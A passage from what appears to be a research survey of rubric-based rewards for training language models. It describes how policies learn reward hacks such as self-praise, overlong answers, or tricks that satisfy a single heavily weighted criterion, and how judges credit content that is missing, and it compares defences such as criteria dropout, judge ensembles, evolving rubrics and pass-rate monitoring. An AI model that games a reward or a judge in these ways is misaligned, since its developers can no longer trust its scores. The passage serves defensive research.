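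Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. By step 600 in science, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. The method is most useful when a developer can't afford to look for that peak. (The gold judge here cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.)

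The science result is more convincing because both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes. The gains in medicine may be noise. With half the criteria dropped, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in a repeat, compared with 23.2% in the ordinary run.

That spread also matters for the claim that dropping 30% to 50% works best. Yang, Guo and colleagues compared five rates, in medicine only:

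| Criteria dropped | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 28.7% | 29.2% | 28.5% | 30.1% | 27.7% |

Their explanation is a trade-off. If few criteria disappear, a shortcut still pays almost every time. If too many disappear, the remaining ones no longer cover what makes an answer good. The mathematics gives some support to the first half. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the difference between attempt $i$'s grade on criterion $j$ and the group's average grade on it. Before GRPO's division, dropping criteria independently multiplies the expected advantage of every attempt by $1-f$ and adds variance of

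$$f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\,\delta_{ij}^2.$$

This variance is greatest at $f = 0.5$ and for attempts whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns an unreliable reward, while an attempt that is better on many criteria is less affected. The researchers present this as an intuition, and single runs that differ by one or two points can't establish an optimum.

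Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and dropout removes half of all criteria at random, it removes all three together only about one time in eight. Dropping them as a block raises that to one in two. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons, but in the one setting with repeated runs, the earlier pair favored ordinary dropout.

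Dropout suits long rubrics. The download rubric has four criteria, so dropout could remove only one at a time. It also offers little protection against a trick that raises every grade at once, such as self-praise, because the trick works whichever criteria remain.

### Criteria and judges that withhold credit

Developers can also penalize known tricks directly. *AdvancedIF* (2025) adds a fixed set of criteria against known failure modes to its training rubrics. The trained model met every criterion on 58.1% of the benchmark's tasks on average, but that result reflects the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the extra criteria contributed.

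*Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, by Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), provides a cleaner test of a length penalty. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The penalty reduced the share of answers that hit a 4,000-character limit from 42.9% to 0.2%, and the HealthBench score rose from 29.6% to 31.4%. Some of that rise may have come from fewer answers being cut off at the limit.

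Penalties of this kind would help correct the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found between rewarding content and penalizing errors, but the developer has to know about a trick before penalizing it. The log-reading agent that Wang and colleagues tested could flag possible tricks once they have begun to spread.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, address a more general error, in which the judge credits content that isn't there. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%, though some answers may have kept traces of the required content because a language model made the edits. A developer could run this deletion test on any judge before using it in training.

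One defence gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. A small reader model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, and the reward rises if it can find the necessary facts there. Compared with an ordinary rubric reward, the full method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question set, by 6 to 20 points. Because the method also revised the rubrics during training, these gains don't show how much the stricter credit rule contributed.

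Using several judges helps only if their disagreements affect the update. Liu, Harrington and colleagues reached 33.8% on HealthBench when they trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone and 29.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. Averaging the two judges gave 30.7%, which was worse than using DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. They then excluded any attempt on which the two scores differed by more than 30% of the scale, giving it the mean reward of the remaining attempts so that its advantage was zero. This affected only about 5% of attempts and raised the result to 34.7%.

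The best version also gave more weight to confident judges and reached 36.4%. However, GPT-4o-mini was both one of its two training judges and the test grader, so the 34.7% result is more reliable evidence. On GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, the best ensemble scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference of less than one question on a 99-question test.

In a hybrid reward, this rule should apply only to the rubric part. If it replaced the whole reward, disagreement between the judges could erase the only pass in a group. The rule also can't catch errors that the judges share.

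### Rubrics that change with the policy

A fixed rubric stops distinguishing between attempts once most of them satisfy it. In *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, the reward under fixed rubrics reached the mid-90s within about 25 steps and stayed there. With rubrics written for the current attempts, it averaged between 67% and 74% and kept changing.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a model trained to write such rubrics. It reads a group of answers and writes yes/no criteria, which a separate, unchanging judge applies. The rubric writer earns a reward for criteria that split the group:

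$$R_{\text{split}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\bar c_j(1-\bar c_j)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $\bar c_j$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $j$. The reward is highest when half the answers meet a criterion, but it says nothing about whether that half is better. Swapping every yes with every no would leave it unchanged and reverse the ranking. The rubric writer therefore earns a second reward if its criteria also put a separate set of answers, whose ranking is already known, in the right order.

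With both rewards, the rubrics picked the better answer 58.1% of the time on average across six benchmarks. Accuracy fell to 56.9% without the known rankings and to 52.7% without the reward for splitting the group. A policy trained with these rubrics won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 58.5% for one trained with fixed rubrics from a much larger model. On all four tests of open-ended writing, updating the rubric writer on the current policy's answers gave better results than keeping the previous version.

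*RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of a single rubric update. It trained two copies of a video-script model from the same checkpoint for 20 steps, one on the original rubric and the other on a revised one. The revised rubric led to higher scores for all three styles of video. However, such updates require more judge calls. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains a rubric writer alongside the policy, needs about 80 per step, compared with 32 for a fixed rubric.

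These experiments show that updated rubrics can provide a better training signal, but not that they are harder to exploit, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. In a comparison by Yang, Guo and colleagues, giving more weight to the criteria that best split a group produced a gold score of 27.0%, below the 28.2% from ordinary training. The gap is small enough to be noise, but a criterion that the policy is learning to exploit is likely to split the group, because some attempts use the trick and others don't yet. Known rankings protect against this only if they include answers that use the trick. For all-fail groups, they would also have to include failures that someone had ranked by usefulness.

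### What execution protects

When at least one answer in a group passes, the execution check can keep a well-written failure below a working solution if the rule for merging the two scores enforces that order. HERO's bounded ranges do this, as do weighted sums with a rubric weight below one half. Tian and colleagues weight the two scores equally, so a wrong answer that meets every criterion ties with a right answer that meets none, unless their veto applies.

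In an all-fail group, the judge's scores alone determine the ranking, so this protection is missing in the very groups the developer added the rubric for.

How badly a judge might rank such attempts varies by task, but one comparison is discouraging. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compared the average rubric score from four judges with how often agents passed a fixed check, and found a correlation of only 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The pass rate was 34.2% in the top tenth of rubric scores, but in the middle of the range, higher scores did not reliably go with more passes.

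Execution results can also train the rubric writer. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), an agent divides its work into subtasks and writes a rubric for each. The trainer samples several attempts at the same subtask and rewards rubrics that rank them in the same order as their verified outcomes. The trainer has to skip any group of attempts that all have the same outcome, so it can't improve the rubric when every attempt fails. Dividing the work still helps, because an agent may complete some subtasks of a job that it never finishes.

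### Partial answers for all-fail groups

Wu and colleagues combined small bonuses with leave-one-out advantages, which brought a modest gain in training. They cap the bonus at 0.15, so when all eight attempts in a group fail, the best one gets an advantage of at most 0.17, compared with 1 for the only passing attempt in a group.

The cap limits each group but not the total over many groups. The last column below multiplies 0.17 by the number of all-fail groups for every group that contains a pass, assuming equally hard tasks:

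| Success rate per attempt | All-fail groups per group with a pass | Most that their top-ranked failures can add up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 124 | 21 |
| 1% | 12 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.01 |

If the judge consistently favors one feature, these updates add up, and at a 1% success rate they could have twice the effect of the single pass. Wu and colleagues' policy solved about 30% of its test problems, and the risk is tiny at that rate, but its training set probably included much harder tasks. Lowering the cap to about 0.025 at a 1% success rate would restore the balance in the 5% row, but the signal might then be too weak to lead the policy to its first passes.

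Giving the judge a reference solution can help, but it isn't enough to prevent exploitation, since the judge in Tan and colleagues' collapsed run had one for every problem. Wu and colleagues also showed their judge a known fix, but neither group compared the same hybrid run with and without the reference.

Another defence is to reduce the rubric's weight as passes appear, so that the tests determine more of the reward once they can separate attempts. None of the experiments covered here tried this with a rubric. The closest is Li and colleagues' switch from partial credit to the binary reward, which brought no clear gain. With GRPO, the trainer would have to apply the weight after computing the advantages. A falling weight would mainly prevent exploitation late in training. The weight is highest at the start, when the judge has the least supervision, and it never falls if the policy learns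 to satisfy the judge before any attempt passes. The schedule therefore needs a deadline after which the weight falls even without passes.

Monitoring the true pass rate is easier in hybrid training than in training on rubrics alone, because the tests already run on every attempt and monitoring requires no gold judge. Tan and colleagues could have used such monitoring to stop their run well before it collapsed. The tests must be sound, or the policy may be exploiting them too.

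This monitoring is slow when the policy rarely passes. Suppose a developer compares two checkpoints and wants an 80% chance of detecting that the pass rate has halved, at the 5% significance level. If the rate starts at 40%, this takes about 80 attempts per checkpoint. If it starts at 1%, it takes about 4,700. If the policy has never passed, its pass rate can't fall any further. Developers can add easier tasks to the monitoring set, since bad behaviour often spreads to them. Tan and colleagues' collapsed policy failed on problems that it had once solved. The log-probability signal from Mahmoud and colleagues doesn't depend on passes either, but they tested it only in training that used rubrics alone.
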